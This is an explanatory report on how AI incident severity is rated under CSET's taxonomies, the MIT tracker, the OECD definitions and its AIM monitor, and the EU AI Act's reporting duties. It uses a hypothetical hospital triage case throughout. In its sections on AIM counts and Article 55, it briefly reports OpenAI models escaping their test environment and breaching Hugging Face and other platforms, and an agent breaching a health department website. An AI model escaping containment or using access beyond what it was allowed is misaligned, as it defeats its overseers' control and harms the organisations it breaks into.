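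Most of the ratings in the export are 1s. Of 1,498 incidents, 1,166 are rated 1 for direct financial harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, only one incident has scored above 1 for direct environmental damage. A 1 can mean trivial harm or no reported harm of that type. The export also contains 0s, which Giudici and colleagues treat as an absence of recorded harm. Anyone counting harmless incidents has to include the 0s and work out which 1s mean no reported harm.

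### The hospital on the MIT scale

The survey criteria are the closest available guide for rating the hospital case, one category at a time.

The patient's physical harm is level 2 because she survived with a lasting injury. Level 4, the rating in the earlier examples, would require the tool to kill at least a hundred people. The rater must still decide whether the harm was direct or indirect. The tool put her too far down a list, and she deteriorated because staff followed it. One rater could call the harm direct because ranking was the tool's whole job, while another could call it indirect because it came about through the staff.

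**Financial loss.** The patient may need care for the rest of her life and may have lost her income. No account gives a figure, so this is an inferred rating. A guess of $800,000 would give a 2, and a guess of $1.2 million would give a 3.

On the psychological harm scale, her distress is level 2 because it affects one person and is therefore "limited in scope". If it never goes away, it is "lasting", which is level 3. The experts in the survey had to round down ambiguous cases, so the rating is 2.

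**Differential treatment.** This stays at 1 unless somebody shows that the tool underrated a particular group.

The other nine categories are also rated 1. The tracker's charts can also sort incidents by their highest rating in any category. If the rater settled on $1.2 million, the hospital incident's highest rating would be the 3 for money, and the patient's injury, which prompted the rating, would not affect it.

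The 38 corrected errors caused no harm, so in this model they add nothing to the profile, except perhaps under "inferred". The hospital would get much the same profile if the tool had made only the one error that injured the patient. On CSET's 2021 scale, however, those errors could make the case severe on their own.

The rating also depends on which account the rater reads. A rater who read the journalist's story of permanent damage would arrive at the profile above. The provider's statement mentions an injury under investigation but not its severity, so a rater who had only that statement could reasonably choose a 1 for physical harm.

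### AIAAIC and the comparison

AIAAIC, an independent repository of incidents and controversies, defines an incident, in the wording Sidhu and colleagues quote, as a "sudden" event that has become public, amounts to a loss, disruption, crisis or emergency, and has caused or could have caused harm. The definition has no severity levels. In July 2023, Hoffmann and Frase described the repository's structured information as high-level and noted that AIAAIC had announced work on its own harm taxonomy.

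This definition gives a yes-or-no answer, and the hospital case would not count as an incident until it became public. The rater would then have to decide whether six weeks of quiet errors were "sudden". The injury helps the case qualify because it is a loss, and the 38 corrected errors help because they could have caused harm.

| | CSET 2021 | CSET 2023 | MIT tracker | AIAAIC's incident definition |
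|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | One overall rating, with harm type in a separate field | Three tangible, three intangible | 13, originally 10 | None |
| Levels | Negligible, minor, moderate, severe, critical | Event, near miss, issue (tangible harm only) | 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) | None |
| Numerical criteria | None | None, but annotators count deaths and injuries | Yes, in deaths and dollars in the related expert survey | None |
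| Near misses | Same level as the harm that nearly happened | A level of their own | No separate level | Count if they could have caused harm |
| Who rates | Two CSET annotators, then peer review | Two CSET annotators, then peer review | A language model | Not applicable |
| Share of the AI Incident Database | 100 incidents, about 6% | Over 200, at least 12% | All, according to MIT | Separate collection |
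| Hospital case | Moderate or severe | Event with one injury, or no AI harm | Physical 2, financial 2 or 3 | Included once public |

The percentages are approximate. They compare the number of annotated incidents with the 1,618 incident numbers that Atherton reports the database had reached by the end of July 2026. The count of annotated incidents for the 2023 taxonomy comes from CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that Arcola's pipeline has classified every incident in the database. This is consistent with Sidhu and colleagues' finding that none of the taxonomies hosted by the database covers all of it, because the MIT severity ratings are on the tracker's own site.

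The schemes with careful human annotators cover a small and ageing part of the collection. CSET's 100 incidents from the 2021 taxonomy provide no information about chatbots released afterwards. The MIT tracker covers the whole collection because a language model annotates the incidents, and its makers describe the patterns in its data as indicative and in need of further checking.

### What happens when categories are added

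MIT's three new categories probably reflect a change in what people were reporting. The AI Incident Database announced in its roundup for August to October 2025 that its editors had begun to track epistemic harms more actively. The next roundup's group on sexual imagery and abuse material includes seven incidents centred on schools and involving minors.

The new categories do let raters score some harms separately. The original ten had no category for the distress of the Australian patient whose AI scribe falsely recorded a drug habit. A rater could have stretched "privacy" to cover the false medical record, or left the whole row at 1. Her distress can now be rated as psychological harm. Sexual images of children are also no longer grouped with insults and spam under "toxic or malicious content".

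Revising a scale's categories makes its ratings harder to compare over time. Sidhu and colleagues see this as an open problem for every incident taxonomy, since categories have to keep up with the technology. If an incident's headline figure is its highest rating in any category, adding a category can raise the figure but can't lower it, provided the other ratings stay the same. Suppose 20 of 100 incidents have a highest rating of 4 or more under the ten categories. If the same incidents are also rated for psychological harm, the number might rise to 26, even though the incidents haven't changed. If somebody rates only new incidents under 13 categories and compares them with older ones rated under ten, an increase caused by the added categories will look like a trend.

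Adding a category can also change the trends in existing ones. MIT reports that "toxic and malicious content" has become more severe over seven years, with fewer negligible ratings each year. If the model put child abuse images only in their new category, some of the worst incidents would leave the old one, and the trend could flatten or reverse. If it rated them in both, the old series would stay comparable, but the same images would be counted twice.

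The remedy is to rate the whole collection again, as the tracker's makers did when they cut the scale from 11 steps to five. Language models make this practical, which Mylius gave as one of his reasons for using them. CSET's annotators would have needed years. But a model can only find psychological harm in a report from 2016 if the journalist wrote about it, and many had no reason to. If the report doesn't mention it, the rating is 1, the same as for an incident that upset nobody. Psychological harm would then seem to grow as reporters became more interested in it, even if the same model rated every year on the same scale.

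Rating everything again also replaces the earlier figures. A government report that quoted the tracker in early 2025 used a 0 to 10 scale that no longer exists, so readers cannot check its numbers against the current site. Old and new versions can also coexist, since the tracker's MIT AI Risk Initiative page for individual incidents still describes ten categories. The initiative plans to reclassify all the reports again with a newer model and revised instructions. Its pilot for that change tested harm severity only in the original ten categories, not in psychological harm, epistemic harm or child sexual exploitation.

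For a trend that starts before the change, the safest choice is to use the ten original categories for every year, all from one run of one model, and to show the three new categories separately, starting from the date they began. Publishers can help by storing the scale version and model name with each rating, so that a 3 from 2025 isn't accidentally grouped with a 3 from 2026.

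## Classifying an event under the OECD definitions

The MIT tracker makes incidents comparable by giving each one numerical scores. The OECD started with shared terms, so that countries would at least use the same name for similar events. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (May 2024) sets out two classes for potential harm and three for actual harm. In every class, the actual or potential harm must come from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system.

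| Class | What puts an event in it |
|---|---|
| Hazard | It could plausibly lead to one of four kinds of harm |
| Serious hazard | It could plausibly lead to a death, a serious form of one of the four harms, or a disaster |
| Incident | It led, directly or indirectly, to one of the four harms |
| Serious incident | It led to a death or a serious form of one of the four harms |
| Disaster | It is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources |

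The four kinds of harm are harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD counts psychological harm as harm to health, financial loss as harm to property, and damage to a person's reputation as a breach of rights. It sets no minimum amount of harm. The case of the Australian patient whose AI scribe invented a drug habit therefore qualifies as an AI incident on two grounds, her distress and the damage to her reputation.

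### Where the classes divide

Hazards and incidents differ in whether the harm has happened, and this is the easiest of the tests to apply. Deciding what counts as a hazard is harder, because the definition covers events that could "plausibly" lead to an incident but sets no minimum probability or time limit. A wrong ranking that a nurse catches qualifies as a hazard, but a loose reading would also include almost any forecast about AI.

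An incident is serious if somebody dies. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a six-hour national power cut wouldn't qualify on that ground, though any deaths it caused would make it serious. For other harms, the definition only repeats the word "serious": serious harm to health, a serious violation of rights, serious harm to property. The OECD says that seriousness depends heavily on context, lets each jurisdiction define it differently, and leaves how to assess it for later. An annex lists eleven dimensions of harm taken from more than 30 frameworks, including reversibility, geographic scale and recurrence, but has no rule for weighing them against each other. The paper also allows small incidents to add up to a serious one but, unlike the EU's rules for banks, doesn't specify how many there must be or how close together.

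Whether an event counts as a disaster depends on the community affected as much as on the harm. If faulty dispatch software delayed ambulances and 20 people died, the event might be a disaster on a small island with one hospital but would probably be a serious incident in a large city. The Boeing 737 Max crashes would probably also be classified as serious incidents, since no society lost its ability to cope.

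### The hospital case

The hospital case is an incident because the tool's ranking led, at least indirectly, to harm to the patient's health. Her injury is lasting, so most raters would call the harm, and therefore the incident, serious. The OECD's definitions don't require this rating, and a country could reserve "serious" for life-threatening injuries. The case was not a disaster because the hospital kept working.

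The delay that left one patient unhurt is a hazard, and so are the 38 errors the nurses corrected, because the OECD counts near misses as hazards. Whether the nurses were part of the system, or whether their check was routine, mattered a great deal under the AI Incident Database's guide and CSET's taxonomy, but here it matters only as evidence of whether harm was plausible. Two of the 40 errors got past the nurses and one of those caused a lasting injury, which weakens the argument that having a nurse check every ranking makes harm implausible. Some of the 38 were probably serious hazards.

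All this assumes that the tool is an AI system, which the OECD defines as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A model that learned from past patients meets that definition. It is doubtful that a fixed formula that adds up points for age and pulse does, and CSET would exclude it.

### What a reporter enters under severity

The OECD definitions did not include a reporting form. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the contents of one for the OECD. They collected 88 possible criteria from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own news monitor (AIM), its scheme for classifying AI systems and its portal of product recalls. They kept 29, of which ten appeared in at least three of the four sources and 19 filled gaps. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material,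 information about the submitter, how the AI system relates to the incident, the type of harm, and severity.

Under severity, the reporter chooses one or more of "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident" and "disaster", or "other" with an explanation. The list has no thresholds of its own and relies on the 2024 definitions. The hospital could tick "serious incident" for the injury and "serious hazard" for the worst of the corrected errors. The tool's provider could tick "incident" and "hazard" for the same six weeks. Both forms would be complete, and anyone counting them by severity would need a further rule, such as taking the highest class ticked.

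The facts that would let a reader check the choice are optional, including the numbers of deaths, injuries and people affected, and the amount of money lost. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional too, so an authority with two minimal reports might struggle to tell whether they described the same event. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more criteria mandatory. The numbers of people hurt would be a good place to start, because they stay usable when another country sets a different threshold for "serious".

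### How AIM assigns its labels

AIM uses the same definitions, but no reporter fills in a form. According to the OECD, OpenAI language models have classified events since November 2024. A small model discards clusters of articles that seem irrelevant, and a larger one uses a summary to label the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated news. The models then label each article individually based on its text, and the cluster takes the most common label.

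That last step can misclassify an event. Suppose five newspapers cover the event at the hospital. Two report the patient's injury, and the other three mention it briefly in articles about what AI triage might do elsewhere. If the software labels those three articles as hazards, the event is classified as a hazard, even though the patient has a lasting injury.

Another model then fills in the harm type and severity. Perset and colleagues describe AIM's severity field as mostly about physical harm, with values that include hazard, injury and death. Such a scale has little room for other losses, such as the 830,000 euros that a woman gave to a scammer posing as Brad Pitt, the case that opens the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*.

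| | Reporting framework | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The person submitting the report | Language models |
| Evidence | The submitter's knowledge and documents | News articles |
| Choices | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster, other | Incident or hazard, with a harm level such as injury or death |
| Hospital case | Probably serious incident, perhaps with serious hazard | Probably incident, injury |

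As of December 2026, entries on the public list of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed no separate severity field. Injury and death appeared as types of physical harm, and the software also assigned them to hazards. One entry with the harm type "Physical (death)" was a warning by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, that AI could cause human extinction. Searching for that harm type with hazards included would mix such warnings with actual deaths.

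The OECD intends to let people submit reports to AIM using the 29 criteria. It announced the plan with the framework in 2025, and its method page still describes the submission process as under development.

### What the counts contain

The OECD's AIM listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entries were from 10 November 2026, and about 19,660 when they were from 5 December. That is an increase of 725 in 25 days, or 29 a day, which fits the higher of the two daily figures on the method page (30, against 10) unless some of the additions were older events. Earlier in the year, Mengesha and colleagues had found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The AI Incident Database grows far more slowly. It had 362 incidents for all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, while AIM's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026.

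Duplicates account for some of this gap. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Incident Database has one record of the event, with a timeline running from 11 July to a technical reconstruction in September. AIM has at least seven records that appear to cover it. The first, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July, ten days after the event. The seventh, the OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 27 August and is mainly about a new mode that lets OpenAI's Codex work for days without human oversight.

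The four-day limit on adding articles probably explains many of the Grok duplicates, but it can't be the only cause of duplication. AIM also compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones it already holds, and a model decides whether to merge them. On 28 July this step still let through both the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) and its *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). The first describes a breach of Hugging Face and one customer account at another company, Modal Labs. The second describes breaches of Hugging Face and four other platforms, with data taken. A rater could reasonably give them different severity levels.

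General news accounts for much of the rest. Of the 20 newest entries on 5 December, AIM labelled eight as incidents and twelve as hazards. The hazards include speeches by Bill Gates and the head of MI6, Tesla's plans for self-driving cars, and a fund to improve the security of cryptocurrencies. None describes an AI system that nearly hurt somebody. Six are at least partly about the fear that AI will break encryption, and two of those cover the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

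The OECD's 2024 paper counts AI-related risks as hazards if they could lead to incidents, so treating the risk to encryption as a hazard is hard to call a mistake. But six articles about that risk then all describe the same hazard.

Some labels contradict the definitions or each other. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photographs. Under the OECD's definitions, that near miss is a hazard, but the software labelled it an incident because AI had a direct role in the attempt. The software labelled a November entry about AI-assisted hacking in Hyderabad a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred, even though the entry's summary includes the phrase "significant financial fraud".

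Mengesha and colleagues think that a database that counts some incidents twice still gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. That may be true of totals, but double counting is still likely to inflate the proportion of severe events. Newspapers write about the worst cases for weeks, so those cases are the most likely to get several entries, while the Australian patient's false medical record would get one at most.

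### Changes of method

Before November 2024, AIM used older machine-learning techniques. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, downloaded data from that version in August 2024 and found that 25% of incidents were labelled "future threat". Hazards made up 37% of the total that Mengesha and colleagues recorded in 2026. More alarming news, the new models or the new label could explain the rise. The OECD is relabelling its older records with the newer method, which should eventually help separate these explanations. Ledford also found that 70% of worker-related incidents in the entertainment industry were future threats, and suggested that heavy coverage of subjects such as the Hollywood strikes makes some industries look more affected than they are.

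AIM's method seems to have changed again. The software's explanations in November and December 2026 mention two categories, "Complementary Information" (updates and responses to earlier incidents) and "Beneficial Use", which don't appear on the method page. Putting follow-up stories in their own category should reduce duplicates. The OECD hasn't published the date it added these categories, so any change in the 2026 counts may partly reflect them.

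### How common the language is

The definitions had wide official support. The co-chairs of the expert group that developed them included people from the European Commission, the US standards agency and the White House, and delegates from countries including Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom commented on drafts. In its *OECD incident report* (2024), the trade body techUK presented the definitions to British companies as a way for industry and regulators to "align on terminology".

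Legislators have made less use of the OECD definitions. Mengesha and colleagues report that by May 2026 only the EU and California required AI-specific incident reports, with New York due to follow in 2027. None of the three laws uses the OECD's five classes. The OECD's "serious incident" resembles the EU's because the OECD followed the draft AI Act, but the OECD required a "serious" breach of rights, while the draft covered any infringement of the relevant obligations. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test the reporting framework, which is not binding.

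The AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident, but the OECD doesn't. The OECD's classes also don't match the levels of numbered scales. The OECD would probably call a sprain an incident and permanent paralysis a serious incident, though both could be level 2 on the MIT survey's scale. Paralysis and a hundred deaths are both serious incidents under the OECD definitions, but the survey puts them two levels apart.

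Two countries that exchange reports can probably rely on the distinction between actual and potential harm if people, rather than AIM's software, apply it. To compare "serious" ratings, they also need to exchange their thresholds or the facts behind the ratings. Australia may soon have to choose its own threshold. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website, the Australian prime minister announced an AI regulator that will require rapid incident reporting, according to AIM. The regulator will need to define what companies have to report.

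## Deciding whether an incident is serious under the EU AI Act

The OECD lets each country set its own threshold for "serious", but members of the European Union share one legal definition. Article 3(49) of the AI Act covers any incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes. Article 73 requires the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) to report such events if the system is high-risk, so an ordinary chatbot could contribute to a death without triggering this requirement. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives examples of this legal category, such as software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery.

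The Act does not define most of the words in its definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes a reading of each. The Commission released it for comment in September 2025, although the Act had required guidance by that August. Law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gave 2 August 2026 as the expected start date for a final version. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a summer 2026 account by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission had still not published one. The readings are therefore proposals, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

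| Outcome in Article 3(49) | Commission's draft reading | Latest report after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Death | No further test | 10 days |
| (a) Serious harm to health | Includes conditions that need a hospital stay and temporary loss of a body function | 15 days |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Irreversible if, for example, somebody has to rebuild it | 2 days |
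| (c) Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference on a large scale | 15 days, or 2 if "widespread" |
| (d) Serious harm to property | Property unusable, with damage above 5% of its price | 15 days |
| (d) Serious harm to the environment | Depends on duration, extent and reversibility | 15 days |

### What the AI system must have done

The Act doesn't define "incident" and doesn't require anyone to report an ordinary one. The European Commission takes "incident" to mean an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and "malfunction" to mean a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and temporary downtime, and it advises against drawing a strict line between incidents and malfunctions.

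This leaves some doubt about errors that the provider expected. Suppose the documentation for the hospital's triage tool states that it ranks one patient in 1,000 too low. Forty errors among 40,000 patients would match that rate, and the provider could argue that the tool hadn't malfunctioned. Forty errors among 400 patients would be a hundred times the stated rate. The Commission's draft lists misclassifications without mentioning a rate, so an authority would probably reject the argument in both cases, but the draft doesn't settle the question.

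The system must also have caused the harm. Like the editors of the AI Incident Database, the Commission uses a but-for test, which it applies to the harm "in its concrete form". A provider has to report once it has established a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, even if it isn't certain.

The definition also covers incidents that an AI system causes indirectly. In one of the Commission's examples, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a doctor relies on the analysis, and the treatment harms the patient. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags somebody as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan. A refused loan is not in itself one of the definition's four outcomes, so it would count only if it infringed a law that protects fundamental rights, such as a ban on discrimination.

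The Commission would exclude harm caused by wrong and unexpected use or by unexpected user errors, but not harm caused by foreseeable misuse. This exclusion matters because the provider makes the first decision on whether to report, and can nearly always try to argue that staff used the system wrongly.

### How bad the outcome must be

The European Commission drew on EU guidance on medical devices to define serious harm to health, and the resulting threshold is fairly low. A condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay is enough. So is a temporary impairment of a body function, which means a broken wrist could count even if it healed completely. Psychological illness counts if it prevents somebody from carrying out significant life activities. The distress of the Australian patient whose AI scribe wrongly recorded a drug habit presumably does not meet that condition.

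The list of serious harms also includes medical or surgical intervention to prevent a life-threatening illness or an impairment. If doctors notice an AI system's mistake in time but have to operate to prevent permanent damage, the operation can be the serious harm. Some events that other schemes would record as near misses therefore count as serious incidents under the Act.

A disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to count as a serious incident. The Commission's test for "serious" is easy to meet, since its examples include a disruption of social and economic activities. Most disruptions that don't qualify are therefore excluded because they are reversible. A six-hour power cut affecting millions of people would not meet the irreversibility test, but the loss of patient records that nobody can restore would. If a provider can't tell within two days whether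 the damage is reversible, the Commission still wants an initial report.

Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For an €80,000 lift with an AI safety component, that minimum is €4,000. A fault that puts the lift out of use and costs €3,000 to repair falls below it, but one that costs €5,000 could be a serious incident. On the scale MIT used for its expert survey, a loss of €5,000 is "negligible". The Commission also considers cultural value, people's livelihoods and knock-on effects. These criteria suit buildings and machines better than money, so it is unclear whether losing one's savings would count as harm to property, as it would under the OECD's definitions.

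The Commission gives less guidance on environmental harm. It refers to two EU directives, on environmental damage and environmental crime, and its list of examples has two general entries followed by a placeholder.

Fundamental rights are the most contentious outcome, because the Act requires harm to health, property or the environment to be serious but sets no such threshold for "the infringement" of obligations that protect rights. The Commission's draft would make an infringement reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". The Commission argues that the phrase "the infringement" should be read narrowly because the reporting duty concerns only serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. Its examples of reportable infringements are a recruitment system that excludes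 candidates because of ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

### Who reports to whom, and how fast

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale, in each member country where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where it occurred, the European Commission would use the business address of the deployer, which is whoever uses the system in their work, such as a hospital. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duties.

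The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days are maximums. Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the time taken must reflect the incident's severity. A provider that established on day 3 that its system had caused a grave injury would be late if it reported on day 14. The Act therefore connects speed with severity, although it sets a shorter limit for an irreversible disruption of a railway than for a death.

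A provider may submit an incomplete first report, which should make it easier to report before the facts are clear. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission of every serious incident.

The start date of the reporting period can determine whether a provider is able to meet the deadline. Suppose a patient is seriously injured, the provider learns of it the same day, and she dies on day 11. The ten-day limit for a death runs from the day the provider or deployer became aware of "the serious incident". If that means the injury, the limit passed before she died. It would be more sensible to count the death as a new outcome with its own ten-day limit, but neither Article 73 nor the draft covers this case.

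The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests in several member countries. The Commission requires a report only if the infringement is also a serious incident, so a breach that is only likely to cause harm would not be reportable. The wording of the Act, however, could suggest that any widespread infringement has to be reported.

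### When the duty begins

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds no provider of a high-risk system before 2 December 2027, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed most of the high-risk rules. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The regulation postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so it still applies from the general date in Article 113. However, Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk, and without them it is hard to say who must comply with Article 73. The amended Article 111(2) is an even bigger obstacle to applying Article 73. The Act applies to high-risk systems that reached the market before the postponed rules take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards,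 so every high-risk system now on sale should be exempt until such a change.

| High-risk system | When Article 73 has practical effect |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| New products, or safety components of them, under the EU product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
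| Older systems whose design changes significantly after those dates | From the change |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Never |

For older systems, whether Article 73 applies depends on when the first unit of that type and model was sold. A provider that sold one copy of a CV-sorting program in November 2027 could keep selling unchanged copies for years without having to report serious incidents under Article 73, while a rival that launched the same product a month later would have to report them.

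Article 73 does not cover cars, aircraft or ships, which the Act leaves to their own laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group, and the Commission must add corresponding duties, including incident reporting, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

Article 111(2) makes it difficult to argue that legislators left Article 73 off the postponed list on purpose and that it binds providers now. Deployers' duty to pass on what they know is also postponed, because it is in Section 3 of Chapter III.

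### The hospital case

If the hospital's 40 wrong rankings had happened in 2026, nobody would have had to report them under Article 73. Suppose instead that the provider first sold the triage tool at the end of 2028 and the six weeks fell in 2029. Annex III of the Act includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the tool is high-risk.

The wrong rankings are misclassifications, and the injured patient's lasting harm is a permanent impairment. Any causal link is indirect because nurses and doctors followed the ranking, but the Commission gives a similar example, in which a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The provider has 15 days to report. The but-for test would fail if the department had been too full to see her any sooner, but the provider might not know that within 15 days. In the meantime,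 a reasonable likelihood of a link would be enough to require a report.

The delay that did not harm the patient is not reportable. Neither are the 38 corrected errors, unless a correction came so late that somebody needed unplanned treatment to prevent an impairment. They would probably come up in the provider's investigation, which must include a risk assessment. If all 40 errors had been caught, Article 73 would not require a report or an investigation, even though the tool had the same fault.

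The answer changes if the tool is a medical device. Article 73(10) limits the reporting duty for medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights, because the EU's device rules have their own reporting system. The provider would report the injury through that system instead of under the AI Act. It would have to report under the AI Act only if the tool infringed fundamental rights, for example by systematically ranking patients of one ethnic group too low, and only if the infringement was on a large scale. The European Commission meant to illustrate this rule but left the example blank in its draft.

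Severity statistics based on AI Act reports will omit injuries from medical devices, which are among the AI products most likely to injure patients. Counting those injuries requires adding medical device reports, which use a similar standard of harm but also cover devices without AI.

Article 73(9) does something similar for providers that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The Commission names the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, the law on the resilience of critical services, and DORA, which covers financial firms. Under the AI Act, these providers would report only infringements of fundamental rights. Examples are a system that repeatedly cuts off low-income areas to save electricity, and a lending model that uses postcodes and rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

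The Commission's reading would limit the duty in this way for all AI systems that run electricity, water, gas, heating, traffic or digital infrastructure. Those are the systems most likely to cause a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so the two-day limit would rarely apply to them. The draft also says that such a disruption, if the provider reported it under NIS2, counts as a serious incident under the AI Act, even though the provider would not have to report it as one.

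Authorities could also disagree about the word "equivalent". Suppose the hospital wrote the triage tool itself, which makes it the provider, and is subject to NIS2. NIS2 requires reports of major disruptions to a service, and one patient's injury isn't such a disruption. If an authority accepted NIS2 as equivalent, the injury might go unreported under both laws. A stricter authority could decide that NIS2 isn't equivalent for injuries because it doesn't cover them.

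### General-purpose models

Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have a separate duty to track and document serious incidents. They must report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, and where appropriate to national authorities. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. As of late 2026, it is the only one of the two duties with much practical effect.

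The definition in Article 3(49) covers AI systems and doesn't mention models, which have no fixed use until somebody builds them into a product. The European Commission therefore left Article 55 out of its draft guidance and referred providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply. The code allows two days for the first report of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for infringements of fundamental rights.

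Three of these limits match Article 73. The five-day limit has no counterpart there because a cybersecurity breach isn't one of the four outcomes. The Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models do count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including the theft of a model's weights. Stealing a general-purpose model's weights would therefore be a serious incident even if the thief never used them and no person or property was harmed. An equivalent theft from the maker of a high-risk recruitment tool would not be a serious incident.

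The guidelines are not binding, so a provider could argue that only the Act's four outcomes count and that a breach without harm is not reportable. The scope of the Article 55 duty is already disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

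The Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm act legal, notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies somewhat more willing to report doubtful cases, though a report could still lead to an investigation. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, makers of products with digital elements have also had to report severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. A company may therefore have to report the same breach twice in the EU, under different thresholds. The Commission has promised to explain later how the duties fit together.

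### Why two authorities could disagree

The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models at EU level, so one body applies the definition of a serious incident to them. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and an incident that occurs in three countries goes to three authorities.

The fundamental rights criterion leaves the most room for disagreement. Suppose a recruitment program wrongly rejects 2,000 women in France, 60 in Slovenia and 40 in Malta. If each authority counts only the women in its own country, the French authority will probably find large-scale interference, but the other two may not. If they count all 2,100, the incident is serious in all three countries. The Commission's draft gives no numerical threshold and doesn't specify which population to count. Its example of a system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender doesn't include the number of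 people affected.

The choice could also change the deadline. An infringement by the same operator in at least three countries at the same time can be "widespread", which cuts the deadline from 15 days to two. The infringement must first be a serious incident, so an authority that counts only its own 40 applicants might never consider the shorter deadline. It must also harm a collective interest. The Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, and they don't include equal treatment at work.

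A national authority could also reject the "large scale" condition, which appears only in the Commission's draft. Suppose the Australian patient's AI scribe had been a high-risk system in the EU. Her false medical record would probably have broken EU data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and protects a fundamental right. On a literal reading of Article 3(49), that one false record is a serious incident, but under the draft it clearly is not. Both positions are defensible. The literal reading follows the text, but it would make almost every unlawful decision by a high-risk system reportable, and the provider would have 15 days to conclude that a law had been broken, which can take courts years.

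The people who classify incidents may also have different habits. Market surveillance authorities mostly deal with unsafe products and may look for a defect that affects many users. They notify equality bodies of rights cases, and those bodies are used to complaints in which one victim is enough. For medical devices, each country also chooses which authority receives reports about rights.

In a 2026 amending regulation, the European Union acknowledged the problem and asked the Commission and national authorities to avoid "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement", naming guidance as one way to reduce the risk. The regulation also centralised some decisions. Providers that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model, or run one within a very large online platform, will normally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This doesn't apply to systems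 for critical infrastructure or to AI related to products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

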